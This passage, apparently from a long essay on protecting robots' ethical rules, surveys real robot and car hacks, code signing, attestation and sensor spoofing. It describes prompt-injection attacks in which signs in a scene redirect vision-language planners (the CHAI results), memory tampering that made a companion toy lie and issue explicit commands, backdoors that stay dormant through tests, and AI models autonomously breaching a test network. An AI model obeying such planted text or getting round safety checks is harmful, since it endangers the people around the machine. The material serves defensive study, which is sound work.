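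Real robots often have routes that bypass a safety check. *ROSClaw* (2026) describes a framework that lets language models control robots and checks each command against a speed limit. A planner could easily get round the limit alone by sending the movement through a different command channel or changing the robot's settings, so the framework also blocks any channel that isn't on a permitted list. On one small robot, its developers allowed speed commands, navigation goals and sensor readings, and disabled the functions for calling other services and changing parameters. *From Intent to Execution Grant* assumes that each deployment has no other routes, so whoever installs the robot has to verify this on site.

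Timing can also leave a gap. The Bristol layer ran its evaluations once a second, and the robot carried on with whatever it was doing in between. That delay hardly matters for a small humanoid walking across a laboratory, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres in a second. The car's check would have to run much more often or approve each movement before it starts.

Isolation is difficult when both the planner and the check are language models. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that use large AI models. In *SoK*, they warn that the planner and the check may share weaknesses, so one attack could get past both. They suggest choosing a check that fails in different ways from the planner. A language model also falls well short of Anderson's third requirement. If a few hundred thousand instructions were too many to test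 completely, a model with billions of parameters is far too large.

Simple limits close to the motors are easier to isolate. According to *PhyAgentOS* (2026), which describes an operating system for robots, limits on joints, speed and force at this level stay active even when the software above them fails. But these limits can't be used to distinguish one pill from another, so the care robot still needs a more complicated check above them. Hardware can also be attacked, and *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) notes that flaws at that level can bypass software safeguards entirely.

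The integrity of the world model differs from the other properties because no cryptographic proof can establish it. A signature can show that an image came from the robot's own camera, but not that the person in the image is real or that the label is on the right box. Engineers can only measure how often the robot is wrong, including when someone puts fake objects in front of it.

Reversibility seems to conflict with the ban on old versions. If staff can undo an update, an intruder may be able to undo one that fixed a flaw. The maker can resolve this by withdrawing flawed versions permanently and reissuing the last good one under a new number. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege also helps. If two people must approve a change, an intruder who steals one person's key can't make the change with that key alone. But two approvals would not have protected the consent rule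 if both people had relied on the same incomplete tests.

The care robot should send its record somewhere that an intruder on the robot can't reach, because a clever intruder can repair the damage from a break-in and alter the record of it. Computers therefore rarely offer the protection of Saltzer and Schroeder's flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can easily get into the cabinet, but the owner will notice the damage. The record should include blocked actions, as ROSClaw's log does, since a run of blocked attempts may be the first sign that someone has corrupted the planner. According to Gong and colleagues, current robots often lack unified records of model updates and of what happened during operation. They also warn that a complete record of life in someone's home itself threatens privacy.

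### Secret rules or public rules

The seven properties do not include confidentiality, but the home has to keep residents' medical records confidential, along with any settings that reveal something about them, such as a note that one resident often refuses medicine. It is harder to decide whether the general rules should be secret.

The rules should be published for the sake of accountability. A relative may want to know how the robot weighs a resident's refusal against the resident's health, and can't object to a rule that nobody outside the company has seen. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design gives a security reason to publish as well. They argue that protection should depend on keys, which are easy to guard and replace, rather than on attackers' ignorance of the design. Outsiders can then look for mistakes, and sceptical users can check that the system is good enough. They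 add that keeping a widely distributed system secret isn't realistic. This applies to popular robots, since anyone can buy one and take it apart.

However, published rules are easier to exploit, and the principle of open design doesn't fully answer this worry. The principle works for locks because a burglar who knows how a lock works still needs the key. But if a robot abandons its task whenever a person shouts for help, anyone who knows this can interrupt it by shouting. The rule can't be restricted to people with a key, because the robot has to obey it for strangers.

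Winfield considered encrypting the rules on Robohub, which would make them harder to read. But the robot must decrypt the rules to use them, so an intruder who controls its computer could probably read them anyway. Encryption alone also doesn't reliably show whether someone has changed the rules.

How much secrecy helps depends on what attackers can learn without reading the rules. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) uses a common classification of attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker can only interact with it. Black-box attacks are the most practical but often less powerful, because they rely on extensive trial and error. Secret rules force more attackers to work this way, but trial and error can be easy with a robot that spends all day among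 strangers. Anyone can discover in a minute that it stops for people, though exact numbers, such as how certain the robot must be that it has seen a person, take longer to find.

A maker could therefore publish the rules and their order of priority but show the detection thresholds only to independent inspectors. The thresholds still need inspection because they can raise moral questions too. For example, if the robot is slower to recognise people in wheelchairs, the residents have a right to know.

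Cryptography offers a partial compromise. Gong and colleagues propose cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs for records of a robot's behaviour, and the same tools could apply to its rules. With a commitment, the maker publishes a short fingerprint of the rules now and can later show a court that the rules haven't changed since. With a zero-knowledge proof, the maker can prove a statement about the rules without revealing them. Both would make it harder for a maker to lie after an accident, but neither would let residents object to a bad rule beforehand.

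On balance, publishing the rules themselves seems better than keeping them secret. Secrecy gives weak protection against a patient observer and makes the maker much less accountable. Designers should in any case assume that a serious attacker has read the rules.

### One robot, three attacks

Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into categories much like the usual confidentiality, integrity and availability. Three attacks on the same robot show where this classification works and where the longer list adds to it.

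In a data theft, an intruder copies months of video and medical records. The theft severely breaches confidentiality and may harm the residents for years, but it leaves integrity and availability intact. All seven properties on the list also still hold, because the robot treats the residents exactly as it did before. A home that used only the list would miss the theft, so it also needs the ordinary security goals.

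In a ransom lock, criminals encrypt the robot's software and demand money. The home loses availability and, strictly speaking, integrity, because the criminals have altered the robot's files. Judged by the longer list, the harm depends largely on what the robot does in the first few seconds. If it puts down what it is carrying and alerts a nurse, the designers' plan for failure has worked, and the home manages without the robot for a while. If it freezes while helping a resident out of a chair, the same attack may cause a fall. In both cases, the staff soon know something is wrong.

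To reverse the preference, an intruder adds a minus sign so that the check favours the worst outcome for the resident. The usual classification treats this as a loss of integrity, and apparently a tiny one. The robot leaks no data and stays online. Like the aggressive robot in the shell game, it might stand still or point to the wrong box, and a passing nurse could think it was helping.

Of the properties on the longer list, the intruder has violated the integrity of the rules and the requirement for authorised changes, and may also have falsified the record. Complete mediation and isolation are worth having only while the rules are intact. Both still hold here, but they now help the intruder, because every action has to pass the reversed check and the planner can't overrule it.

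The usual classification covers this attack under "integrity", but that category also includes a corrupted music playlist. A security team that ranked incidents by records stolen or hours offline would put the reversed preference last, even though it is the only one of the three that makes the robot work against the residents.

### What ordinary cybersecurity doesn't cover

Much of computer security is deciding who may do what. In Anderson's scheme, a table shows whether a program may read or write a file, and that permission stays the same until somebody changes the table. But a robot's command can be valid, come from an authorised person and still injure someone. Huang and colleagues give the example of "move forward", which may be safe in open space but catastrophic near a cliff or a person. Neither a list of permitted commands nor a speed limit can distinguish the two cases.

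*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, argues that safety is "not compositional", meaning that a series of individually safe decisions can be unsafe as a whole. The care robot might move a chair into the corridor and later switch off the corridor light. Each action could pass its check, but a resident could still trip over the chair in the dark. An attacker could exploit this by requesting only steps that look harmless.

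Ma and colleagues describe attackers who change a robot's surroundings, by rearranging objects or adding misleading patterns, instead of breaking into its systems. Such changes bypass digital defences, leave no signs of a break-in for a company to find, and can keep working after a software update.

A corrupted machine may also work normally most of the time. A backdoor stays dormant until its trigger appears, so the robot can pass months of routine tests. Ordinary software has backdoors too, and a thief who alters bank records leaves the bank's computers running normally. But banks can compare their records with those of other banks, while the care robot's staff may have nothing to compare its choices with unless they keep an independent record of what each resident should have received.

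Ordinary security also aims to make a system obey the right person. Saltzer and Schroeder define "unauthorized" as contrary to the wishes of whoever controls the information. An ethical constraint has to protect people who have no such control, such as a visitor who never agreed to share a corridor with a robot, and sometimes it has to protect them from the owner. If the home's manager told the robot to ignore refusals because they waste staff time, the order would be authorised in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense but would still defeat the constraint. The consent rule in Zhan and colleagues' camera example reflects this wider duty by requiring agreement from everyone affected, not just the person giving the order.

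Recovery is also less useful when the harm is physical. Saltzer and Schroeder mention that if the owners of a military plan know an enemy has seen it, they may be able to write a new one and make the stolen plan worthless. A company can restore deleted files from a backup. The home can restore the robot's rules, but this won't undo an overdose. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) distinguishes methods that block or change an unsafe action from those that detect a violation afterwards. If an action could injure someone, detecting it afterwards is a poor substitute for blocking or changing it, though detection may prevent the next injury.

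Finally, an attacker can exploit the protection itself. The reversed check is the worst case, but an attacker can also use a robot's unaltered caution to stop it. Ordinary cybersecurity has a similar weakness, since anyone can lock a colleague out of an account by typing the wrong password too many times. But unlike a locked account, a check that chooses actions can push someone towards the wrong pills.

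### Is this just safety engineering?

Much of the work is the same as for any other computer. The home still needs strong passwords, prompt updates, encrypted connections and staff accounts with as few privileges as possible. Anderson's reference monitor relies on other measures to identify users, protect communications and keep intruders away from the equipment. The care robot's check relies on them too, and real robots have had serious vulnerabilities in these areas. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) warns that flaws outside the AI model can quietly undermine its safety even when the model behaves as intended.

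Physical danger from hacked computers isn't new, and it has arisen in machines without ethical rules. Loke (2019), in *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things*, recalls that researchers knew by 2008 that implantable heart defibrillators could be hacked, and that hackers later took remote control of a Jeep on the road.

A sceptic could go further and say that the whole subject is ordinary safety engineering. Safety engineers have long used independent monitors, emergency stops, accident records and planned responses to failure. They also know that a machine can be dangerous even if every part works. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) credits earlier work in safety engineering with the principle that safety is a control problem and not merely a property of components. Most of the seven properties would be familiar to an engineer who knew nothing about machine ethics.

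The objection is right about many of the tools, but those tools often assume that failures are accidental. Suppose the care robot has two sensors, and each misses one person in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same person about one time in a million. An attacker who finds a disguise that fools both can make them fail together at will. Anderson made the same complaint about the computers of 1972, and Saltzer and Schroeder did not count features that only prevent mistakes as security. *From bits to atoms* (2026) therefore calls for engineers to design safety and security together, which would remove much of the disagreement about names.

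Safety engineering also aims mainly to prevent injury and damage. That covers nearly everything for a robot whose only ethical constraint is to stop for people, so the sceptic has a strong case there. The care robot has other constraints that need protection. If an intruder removed its rule about refusals, it might still pass a test that counted only injuries. It might give every resident the correct pills at the correct time and never hurt anyone, while ignoring anyone who said no.

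## Securing the software, the stored rules and the update channel

To remove the care robot's rule about refusals, an intruder must control the computer that stores it or the cloud account that sends the robot its updates and commands. The intruder can then defeat an ethical constraint by editing the rules, making the program skip the check, or sending commands straight to the motors.

In 2017 the security company IOActive broke into the control software of robot arms made by Universal Robots, which work beside people without a cage. Fortune (2017) reported that IOActive could disable key safety features remotely. IOActive also found flaws in the Nao, the humanoid robot that Vanderelst and Winfield used for their shell game.

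If an attacker edits the stored rules, somebody can find the altered file. But an attacker who sends direct commands leaves every file unchanged, so a proof that the rules are intact won't reveal the attack.

### Cars

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee on a St Louis highway while a *Wired* reporter was driving it. From miles away, they used the mobile network to break into the car's entertainment system. They reprogrammed a chip that linked this system to the car's internal network, which let them send commands to other parts of the car. They cut the transmission on the highway and later disabled the brakes at low speed. Within days, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

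The Jeep had no ethical rules, but even good ones wouldn't have helped, because the forged commands reached the brakes without passing through a planner. Miller and Valasek could turn the steering wheel only at low speed in reverse, because a built-in limit made the car accept steering commands only for parking. They got round this limit in 2016, but only with a laptop plugged into the car.

Later researchers often got in through carmakers' web services. In 2024, a group that included Sam Curry showed that it could locate, unlock and start any of millions of Kias using only the car's licence plate number. In January 2025, Curry and Shubham Shah described taking over an employee's account on a Subaru staff website, which gave them similar powers over Subarus in the United States, Canada and Japan. Both companies had repaired the flaws by then, and neither attack reached the steering or brakes.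 Also in 2025, the security company PCAutomotive showed that it could remotely turn the steering wheel of a 2020 Nissan Leaf, even while the car was moving.

### Robots that a stranger nearby can take over

On 27 August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to gain full control of the computer that moves the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. An attacker could start one from within Bluetooth range. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) traces this attack to a combination of weaknesses. The robot accepted the first setup messages from anyone nearby. Unitree's cloud service gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking ownership. The key gave access to the Wi-Fi setup program, which contained a memory error.

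Laflamme calls the attack "wormable", meaning that a hacked G1 could pass it to the next one in range, but tested this with only two robots in one room. The ownership check that Unitree added in July stops the attack as Laflamme demonstrated it. Someone who already has a robot's key could still exploit the remaining flaws in the software that Laflamme tested. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released new software on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme hasn't verified this.

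Unitree had faced much the same problem a year earlier. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a Bluetooth flaw that the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found in two of its four-legged robots and two of its humanoids. An attack using this flaw could also spread from robot to robot.

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces and security teams use. Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, published three high-severity flaws in it on 27 July 2026, in *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026). The most basic is a missing login, which lets anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi watch through its cameras, move it, manage its sensors and trigger its emergency stop. A person with a modified app can also join the operator's session unnoticed, and an attacker on the local network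 can disconnect the operator and keep control.

INCIBE knew of no fix for any of these flaws. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), which INCIBE published in October 2025, had listed three others, one of them critical, in an older version of the robot's software. Attackers have to be close to the robot to exploit the 2026 flaws, but an army's opponents may well be that close.

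### One cloud flaw, thousands of robots

Tom's Hardware reported that attackers could control Shark robot vacuums remotely. Each vacuum used a digital certificate to identify itself to Amazon's cloud, but the certificate wasn't restricted to that vacuum. A researcher known as tokay0 bought two vacuums, extracted the certificate from one and used it to control the other, exposing the second vacuum's live camera, map of the home and Wi-Fi password.

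During a day of monitoring one region of Amazon's cloud, tokay0 counted over 1.5 million serial numbers belonging to Shark devices. When the researcher probed the command feature, roughly 674,000 devices replied, according to Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*. This is an estimate of how many vacuums an attacker might have reached, not how many were hacked. The researcher reported the flaw on 1 March, and the manufacturer, SharkNinja, fixed it entirely in the cloud on 20 July, so owners didn't have to install anything.

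Another researcher, Sammy Azdoufal, came across a comparable flaw in DJI's robot vacuums while using an AI coding assistant. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

Azdoufal's next discovery is closer to an attack on ethical rules. Energize Lab sells the Eiliko, a companion toy that talks using a language model. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes how Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the whole active fleet. Azdoufal could also change what the robots said, and in a demonstration for *The Verge* altered the memory of a reporter's Eiliko and the way its language model responded. The toy then falsely told the reporter that both parents had died in a car crash, and maintained that the Earth is flat.

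Some safeguards still worked. The toy warned the reporter not to get into a stranger's car, and it didn't endorse the false claim that vaccines cause autism. These responses may have come from the language model's training, which editing the toy's memory wouldn't change. But in a later test, the toy gave sexually explicit, coercive commands. Azdoufal said an attacker could change the whole fleet at once. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposed data.

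The Eiliko can do little physical harm, but a care robot could do much more if its maker stored its constitution on a server with the same weaknesses.

### How many flaws makers repair

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database on 2 December 2026 that lists publicly known flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives these figures from its first analysis, which used data up to 16 November:

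- An attacker could exploit 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws (79.1%) over a network or from nearby. Only 8 required touching the hardware.
- Of the 255 flaws specific to robots, 167 (65.5%) were open to attack over a network with no login and no action by the user.
- The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of those 255 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software.
- It judged that 81 of the 255 (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety.

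These figures count flaws rather than affected machines, so a flaw in hundreds of thousands of vacuums counts as much as one in a rare prototype. Makers may also have quietly repaired some of the flaws that have no confirmed fix. Even so, the large gap between robots and AI software suggests that robot makers are slower to repair flaws, or at least to announce repairs.

IOActive's experience supports the less charitable reading. Four of the six manufacturers it contacted in 2017 responded. Two promised repairs that never came, and one flaw went unfixed for more than a year. IOActive (2026) sees the same pattern in a recent study that used an AI tool to find flaws in three robots. One was a window cleaner whose suction an attacker could switch off from 70 metres away. When the researchers contacted the manufacturers, Hypershell replied that it wasn't pursuing vulnerability reports.

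### Signed code and secure boot

Some ECOVACS robot vacuums downloaded code without checking its integrity. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warns in *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* that an attacker could exploit the flaws listed there to send malicious updates.

Digital signatures are the standard defence. The maker computes a short fingerprint of the update, called a hash, and signs it with a private key. The robot stores the matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't create one. The robot computes the hash of the file it receives and installs the file only if the signature is valid for that hash. If an intruder has added even one minus sign to the rules, the hash will be different and the robot will reject the update.

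Secure boot applies the same test whenever the robot starts. A small program in permanent memory verifies the next program before running it, that program verifies the one after it, and so on up to the planner and the ethical check. The chain must also cover the rules, their weights and any written constitution. If the constitution is in a text file outside the chain, an intruder can rewrite it and the robot will still start normally.

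Signatures and secure boot don't stop an attack on genuine software while it is running. The G1's Wi-Fi setup program was Unitree's own, so it would have passed a signature check despite its memory error. Restarting the robot might remove an intruder's changes, but the intruder could exploit the same error again.

A maker also cannot sign information in advance if it has to change during use, such as the Eiliko's memory, which the toy updates from conversations. Designers can keep the ethical rules out of this memory and instruct the language model to give the signed rules priority, but the model may not always follow this instruction.

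Signature methods may also become outdated. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the US National Security Agency recently said AI companies had told it of discoveries posing a "significant threat" to encryption systems. A car may stay on the road for fifteen years, and if its first boot program is permanent, the signature method in that program can't be replaced. A carmaker would therefore be wise to include a second method from the start.

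### Why encrypting the rules doesn't protect them

Vanderelst and Winfield doubted that encryption would protect a robot's rules from someone prepared to steal the keys. Unitree's 2025 flaws illustrate their point. All the affected robots had the same built-in encryption key, according to BeyondMachines, and once the researchers published it, the encryption protected none of them.

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt a file. An attacker who extracts the key from one robot can read the rules, write new ones and encrypt them so that every robot with that key will accept them. Some common forms of encryption allow tampering even without the key, because changing one bit of the encrypted file changes the corresponding bit of the decrypted file. Changing a single bit can reverse the sign of a weight.

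Signatures are safer because each robot contains only the public key. An intruder who copies every file still can't sign new rules, and can't replace the public key if it is in read-only memory. The maker can guard its one private key much more carefully than thousands of copies of a secret key in customers' homes, but anyone who steals the private key can send new rules to the whole fleet.

### Keys in hardware and separate credentials

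Robots still need some secrets of their own, such as a key that identifies them to the maker's servers. A security chip can store this key and do the calculations that use it, so the key never enters the main computer. This would have made it much harder for tokay0 to extract a certificate's key from one vacuum and use it elsewhere.

Even if a chip keeps the robot's key secret, an intruder who controls the robot can make the chip use it. The maker's private key has the same weakness. Special hardware can prevent anyone from copying that key, but an intruder in the company's network may be able to submit a malicious update and have the hardware sign it.

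Security chips can also have flaws. Anthropic's Claude models found one in Caliptra, an open-source design for such chips, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Caliptra's developers have patched it.

Each machine should have its own key. ECOVACS used one fixed key to encrypt Bluetooth messages on its robot lawnmowers and vacuums. GCVE's *ECOVACS lawnmowers and vacuums static BLE GATT encryption key*, an entry in a vulnerability database, warns that an attacker within Bluetooth range can control any robot that shares the key. With separate keys, an attacker who breaks into one robot gets only that robot's key.

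The Shark case shows why separate credentials aren't enough. Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State, whom Rogerson quotes, called it "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what they may do. Amazon's cloud could recognise a genuine Shark certificate, but SharkNinja's settings let that certificate command other people's vacuums. Unitree's key service had a similar flaw, since it recognised genuine customers but didn't check which robot each one owned.

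A server therefore has to check that the sender of each command is allowed to control that particular robot. This check does not stop someone who takes over the maker's account, if that account can command every robot. The maker can reduce the danger by having its robots refuse rule changes without a valid signature, whichever account sends them.

### Attestation and old versions

Secure boot stops a robot from starting altered software, while attestation lets somebody else verify what it has started. A security chip keeps a running value r, which begins at zero when the robot is switched on. For each program or rule file p that the robot loads, the chip updates the value:

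r ← H(r ‖ H(p))

H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values. The final r depends on every file and the order in which the robot loaded them. An intruder can't set r to a chosen value by loading another file later. A server then sends the robot a random number, and the chip signs r together with that number. The server compares r with the value for the approved software. Because the number is new each time, a hacked robot can't reuse an answer from before the attack.

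The care home could keep its robot on the charging dock until the robot passed this test. But r describes the files as they were when they were loaded. If an intruder reverses the resident's score in working memory at noon, r will still have its morning value. Repeating the measurement during the day would narrow this gap, but an intruder could still make and undo a change between two measurements. Attestation also wouldn't detect an attack like the one that exploited the Vision 60's missing login, because the attacker sends commands through approved software.

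If only the maker has the list of approved values, attestation proves that the robot is running what the maker wants, which doesn't protect against a dishonest maker. An independent inspector with a copy of the list could at least notice when the maker changed the rules without telling anyone.

Old versions need a separate defence, because last year's rules still have a valid signature. The usual one is a hardware counter that can only increase. The robot accepts only software whose version number is at least the counter's value. After installing a security fix, it raises the counter to the new version number, so an intruder can no longer reinstall the flawed version.

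Staff can still undo a bad update if the maker reissues the last good version under a new number. But the counter doesn't help if an attacker blocks new versions, because the flawed version is then the latest one the robot has received. An expiry date on each version would reveal the problem, but designers would have to decide what a robot with expired rules should do.

### Two approvals for a rule change

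Curry and Shah needed only one employee's account to reach Subaru's customers. To avoid this weakness, a maker can require two people to approve every change to the ethical rules. Each person should sign with a separate key, and the robot itself should check for both signatures, because an intruder who controls the maker's website can skip a requirement that only the website enforces.

Requiring two people to sign each update stops a thief with one stolen key, and also a single dishonest employee. It doesn't help much if both people rely on the same compromised computer, which could display a harmless change and submit a different one for signing. The two approvers can guard against this by building the update from its source code on separate computers and comparing the hashes.

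The two keyholders may also have the same boss. Vanderelst and Winfield saw no technical defence against a dishonest manufacturer, and requiring two signatures from inside the company doesn't provide one. Giving the second key to an outside inspector would, but it would also slow updates. That delay seems acceptable for the ethical rules, which should rarely need an urgent change, but not for every security repair.

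### A separate processor for the check

A maker can also plan for an attack in which an intruder takes over the main computer. It can put the ethical check on a separate processor and route every motor command through it. The intruder can then propose any action, but can't skip the check or edit its rules.

A check that runs on its own processor works only if the main computer can't reprogram that processor. The Jeep that Miller and Valasek hacked had a chip between its entertainment system and its internal network, and they got past it by rewriting the chip's software from the entertainment system. The check therefore needs its own update channel with its own key, or updates that somebody has to install by hand. Fiat Chrysler sent Jeep owners their repair on USB sticks. Updating by hand is slow, but an attacker can't use it to change a million cars overnight. The files still need signatures,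 because a criminal could mail owners fake sticks.

The check also needs reliable information. If its world model comes from the main computer, an intruder who controls that computer can make an occupied corridor appear empty. A processor that enforces a simple rule, such as stopping half a metre from any obstacle, can use its own distance sensor. A rule about refusals is much harder to separate from the main computer, because the check has to detect and interpret the resident's refusal. It would need cameras, microphones and probably a language model, and would soon be as complicated as the planner.

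For most robots, it makes sense to put the simple physical limits on the separate processor and the more complex rules on the main computer, protected by signatures and attestation. The rules about refusals and pills would then be less well protected than the limit on the arm's force.

### The price of an attack

Skilled attackers used to be scarce, but AI systems can now do some of their work at very low cost. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security than in its earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run.

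GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their cybersecurity safeguards, so a member of the public couldn't expect the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network, which was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. However, they had no internet access, and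 AISI regards the result as a minimum estimate of their abilities.

Zero Energy contained no robots, so the test doesn't show what it costs to hack one. It is more relevant to the maker's own office network, which may give access to the signing system and to staff accounts that can command the fleet. An attacker who controlled these could reach every machine the company had sold, and that access would be worth far more than a few hundred dollars. The accidental head start is also realistic enough for a maker to plan for, since one infected laptop could give an attacker a similar foothold. The private key for ethical rules therefore belongs on a computer with no connection to the office network.

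Makers can also use AI to look for flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in Anthropic's tests, Claude found 11 of 21 known historical bugs when given a codebase and no hints. A robot maker could run such a search before each release, but would still have to fix the bugs it found.

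## Protecting the machine's picture of its surroundings

Even if a maker fixes every bug and signs every rule, a sensor attack can still make the machine misapply its rules by falsifying its world model. Suppose a robot must stay at least a metre away from people. If an attacker makes somebody appear two metres farther away than they are, the robot can obey the rule in its own calculations and still hit them. Attestation wouldn't detect the attack, because the robot would still be running the approved software and rule.

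### Ways to falsify a scene

A common method is to print a pattern that misleads image recognition. An attacker might put stickers on a stop sign so that a car's camera fails to recognise it, or put up a poster that the camera mistakes for a sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. Fortune (2020) described how researchers at the security company McAfee misled an older Tesla's camera system with an altered speed-limit sign. They could do it only by repeating a particular sequence of events involving the driver-assistance function, and they didn't find the same weakness when they tested a newer camera system from the supplier Mobileye.

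Patterns can also make a machine misjudge distance. A stereo camera estimates an object's distance by matching points between two images taken from slightly different positions. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) showed that simple repeating patterns can disrupt this matching. With one commercial camera, the patterns could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

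LiDAR sensors measure distance by timing reflected laser pulses. An attacker can aim another laser at the sensor to add false objects or overwrite real ones, and even a mirror can mislead it. In a simulation from *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a false object of the kind a mirror creates made a car brake from over 25 kilometres an hour to a standstill in about a second. Thermal cameras can help a car detect pedestrians at night, but Parker (2026), in *Not a Software Bug or Hack*, reports that heat sources can hide a pedestrian from the cameras, create false obstacles or leave ghost images that last for minutes.

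Some attacks make a machine misjudge its own position. Attackers can do this with false satellite signals, or with lasers if the machine locates itself by comparing LiDAR readings with a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reported position errors of more than 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, in tests of three popular positioning methods on real ground vehicles. A car with an error that large could leave the road or fail to obey a traffic light.

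Attackers can also exploit cars that share what they detect with one another. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. One car sent false reports that placed another vehicle up to half a metre from its true position. When this made a vehicle in the next lane seem to intrude, the car receiving the reports braked needlessly on 9 of 12 clear roads. When it made a stopped vehicle seem to be out of the way, the receiving car braked late in 4 of 10 cases, with less than 1.5 seconds left before a collision instead of 2.6.

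### Signs that the machine takes as orders

If a vision-language model plans the machine's actions, an attacker can try to redirect it by writing an instruction on a sign, because the model reads text in the scene as well as recognising objects. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for signs that would work from many viewpoints, varying both the words and their appearance. They assumed the attacker knew the machine's task and instructions and could query the model, but had no access to its internals.

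The table shows how often two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL, gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows are for images the researchers hadn't used when designing the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o without sign | GPT-4o with sign | InternVL without sign | InternVL with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing where to land | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone identifying a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
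| Car choosing a manoeuvre | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Small robot car, sign on the obstacle ahead | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Small robot car, sign to one side | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The columns without a sign show that InternVL often gave the wrong answer even when it wasn't attacked. In the driving task, the sign added only 18 percentage points to its errors, compared with 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to attack because it reads text better. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current models. But if that explanation is right, improving how well models read won't solve the problem on its own.

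For the last two rows, the researchers placed a second robot directly in front of the first, so the right answer was to stop. They appear to have scored the model's commands for photographs from the robot's camera, without counting collisions. GPT-4o mentioned both the robot ahead and the danger of a crash in its explanation, but treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to go. It identified the objects correctly but mistakenly trusted a sign that anyone could have put there. In a separate flight simulation, a drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. Once the debris-covered roof had a sign calling it safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

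### A planner that shares out risk

Most driving planners use numbers where these models use words. One of the most explicit about ethics is the planner that Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed to distribute risk fairly among road users. It generates many possible paths, called trajectories, and calculates a risk to each road user from each trajectory u:

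R = p × H

Here p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would cause, from 0 (none) to 1 (the greatest possible). The planner calculates this throughout the trajectory and keeps the highest value. It estimates H from the masses and speeds of the two road users, the angle of impact and the part of the vehicle involved, with separate formulas for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. By design, it does not use age, gender or other personal characteristics.

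The planner then sorts the trajectories into four levels, from best to worst: those that are valid, those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, those that would cause a collision, and those that are physically impossible. It chooses the trajectory with the lowest cost from the best level that contains any. The cost of a valid trajectory includes comfort and progress as well as risk, but at lower levels only risk counts.

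The cost of risk that Geisslinger and colleagues define can be written as:

J_Risk = w_B × (J_B − J_R) + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M

The w values are adjustable weights, and each J expresses an ethical principle:

- J_B, the Bayes principle, is the average risk to all detected road users.
- J_E, the equality principle, is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- J_M, the maximin principle, is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1 to reduce its influence.
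- J_R, the responsibility principle, is the sum of r × R over all road users. The value r runs from 0 to just below 1 and increases with a person's responsibility for the danger, for example because they are breaking a traffic rule.

The maximum acceptable risk is the fifth principle. The minus sign before J_R means that the planner gives less weight to risks that people bring on themselves. (The published formula for J_R doesn't divide by the number of road users, as J_B does, but the explanation of r makes sense only if it should.)

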